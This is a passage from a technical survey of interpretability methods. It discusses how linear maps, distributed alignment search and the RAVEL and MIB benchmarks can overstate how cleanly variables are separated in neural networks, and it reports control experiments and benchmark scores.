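A linear map can use v and u − v as its new coordinates. Setting v to zero while holding u − v fixed changes u to 0 on shape trials and leaves it at c on colour trials. Setting u − v to zero while holding v fixed leaves u at s on shape trials and changes it to 0 on colour trials. This is a perfect double dissociation, although both tasks depend on the same unit, u. It occurs because, in the new coordinates, the idle unit v determines when u is erased. The map's condition number is only about 2.6, so a bound on stretching would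 not exclude it, but no rotation can produce the same result.

Saha and colleagues tested the objection with several controls. In the motion and colour networks, learned maps had an average index of 0.26 in this experiment, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In a vision model, training with random content and style labels gave results close to chance.

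These controls show that the method does not create a separation out of nothing, but they do not rule out the case of u and v. A random map would almost never pick out v, and shuffled answers would give the search nothing to find. Pairs of tasks that share a computation are a better test. In one pair, both tasks required the same comparison of two stimuli, but only one had a delay between them. In another, both required that comparison, but only one included an irrelevant second set of stimuli. The highest index for any linear map on these pairs was 0.05 in the softplus networks and 0.002 in the tanh networks. These networks also receive a signal that identifies the task, so the method would probably have separated these pairs too if it could easily exploit idle task-specific activity.

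A more direct test would be to change only the activity that the map reads and see whether the output changes. In the example, changing v alone has no effect, so the network does not use v. Researchers should also be more cautious about maps that stretch the activations a great deal, such as some of those for the vision model, which had condition numbers of around 10,000.

### Learned subspaces that outperform the whole layer

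Interchange interventions on learned subspaces have a similar weakness. Geiger and colleagues developed the standard method for finding such a subspace, distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns a subspace for which swapping in the source value produces the answer a proposed algorithm predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask why swapping these subspaces often changes the output more than swapping the entire activation vector.

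Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, and that going from the base input to the source raises h₁ by 3 and lowers h₂ by 2. Swapping both units raises the output by 1, while swapping h₁ alone raises it by 3, because the change in h₂ no longer cancels part of the change in h₁. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, swapping part of a layer can have a larger effect than swapping all of it only when the rest of the layer changes the output in the opposite direction. A larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the subspace isolates the variable more cleanly.

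Training can select for such directions. DAS usually rewards a larger effect without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it found a direction just before the output that changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess effect disappeared.

DAS also found effects in places where the network seems to have none. In six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz identified 4,630 combinations of layer and text region where swapping the whole activation had no clear positive effect. DAS produced a clear positive effect at 4,300 of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation at the place where DAS is applied. That swap requires no training, so it cannot introduce an effect of its own.

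### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

Swapping the whole activation is a less useful comparison when an intervention is supposed to leave some information unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this case. Its entities include cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

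To test a proposed continent subspace, the researcher gives the model "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the subspace's value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap should leave the answer to "People in Paris speak" as "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

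An intervention that did nothing would have a Cause score near 0% and an Iso score near 100%, so it would get a Disentangle score of about 50%. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on the residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, at the last token of the entity's name:

| What the intervention swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
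| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Units, trained for Cause and Iso | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| A subspace found by DAS, trained for Cause only | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| A subspace found by DAS, trained for Cause and Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The third and fifth rows give the fairest comparison between units and directions, because training had the same two goals for both. Directions separated the attributes better, as expected in the residual stream, where single axes have no special status. SAE features scored slightly lower than doing nothing. This may be partly because the SAE does not reproduce the activations exactly, which Huang and colleagues describe as an important caveat.

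Language and continent were separable, but country and language were not, and neither were latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model rather than from any one method. For country and language, the failure may reflect sensible processing, because if a model infers a city's language from its country, changing the country should change the language too. That explanation doesn't work for latitude and longitude, which are only weakly related.

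*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a larger benchmark that later incorporated RAVEL, found that DAS was the best method for locating variables such as these, and that SAE features were no better than ordinary units. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), half the test pairs in MIB's version of RAVEL concern the attribute that the intervention should change. An intervention that changes nothing should therefore still score about 50%.

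Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how much RAVEL scores vary by testing the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The Disentangle score hardly changed, so a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would be reliable. The Cause score varied more, and a difference would need to be about 0.075 to be reliable. Chanin could not test whether either score is higher for SAEs that find the right features, because RAVEL requires a real language model, whose true features are unknown.

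More flexible maps have since raised the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results for Llama 3.1 8B. For the country attribute, the best layer scored 53% when the intervention swapped the whole activation, 57% with SAE features, 59% with units, 64% with DAS and 79% with a DAS variant that adds a nonlinear function. They warn that a nonlinear map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues showed for models with random weights. The gain from 59% to 64% comes from allowing directions instead of units. The further gain to 79% might come from the map. Without a control, such as the same search on an untrained model, that gain is not good evidence that Llama separates a city's country from its other attributes.
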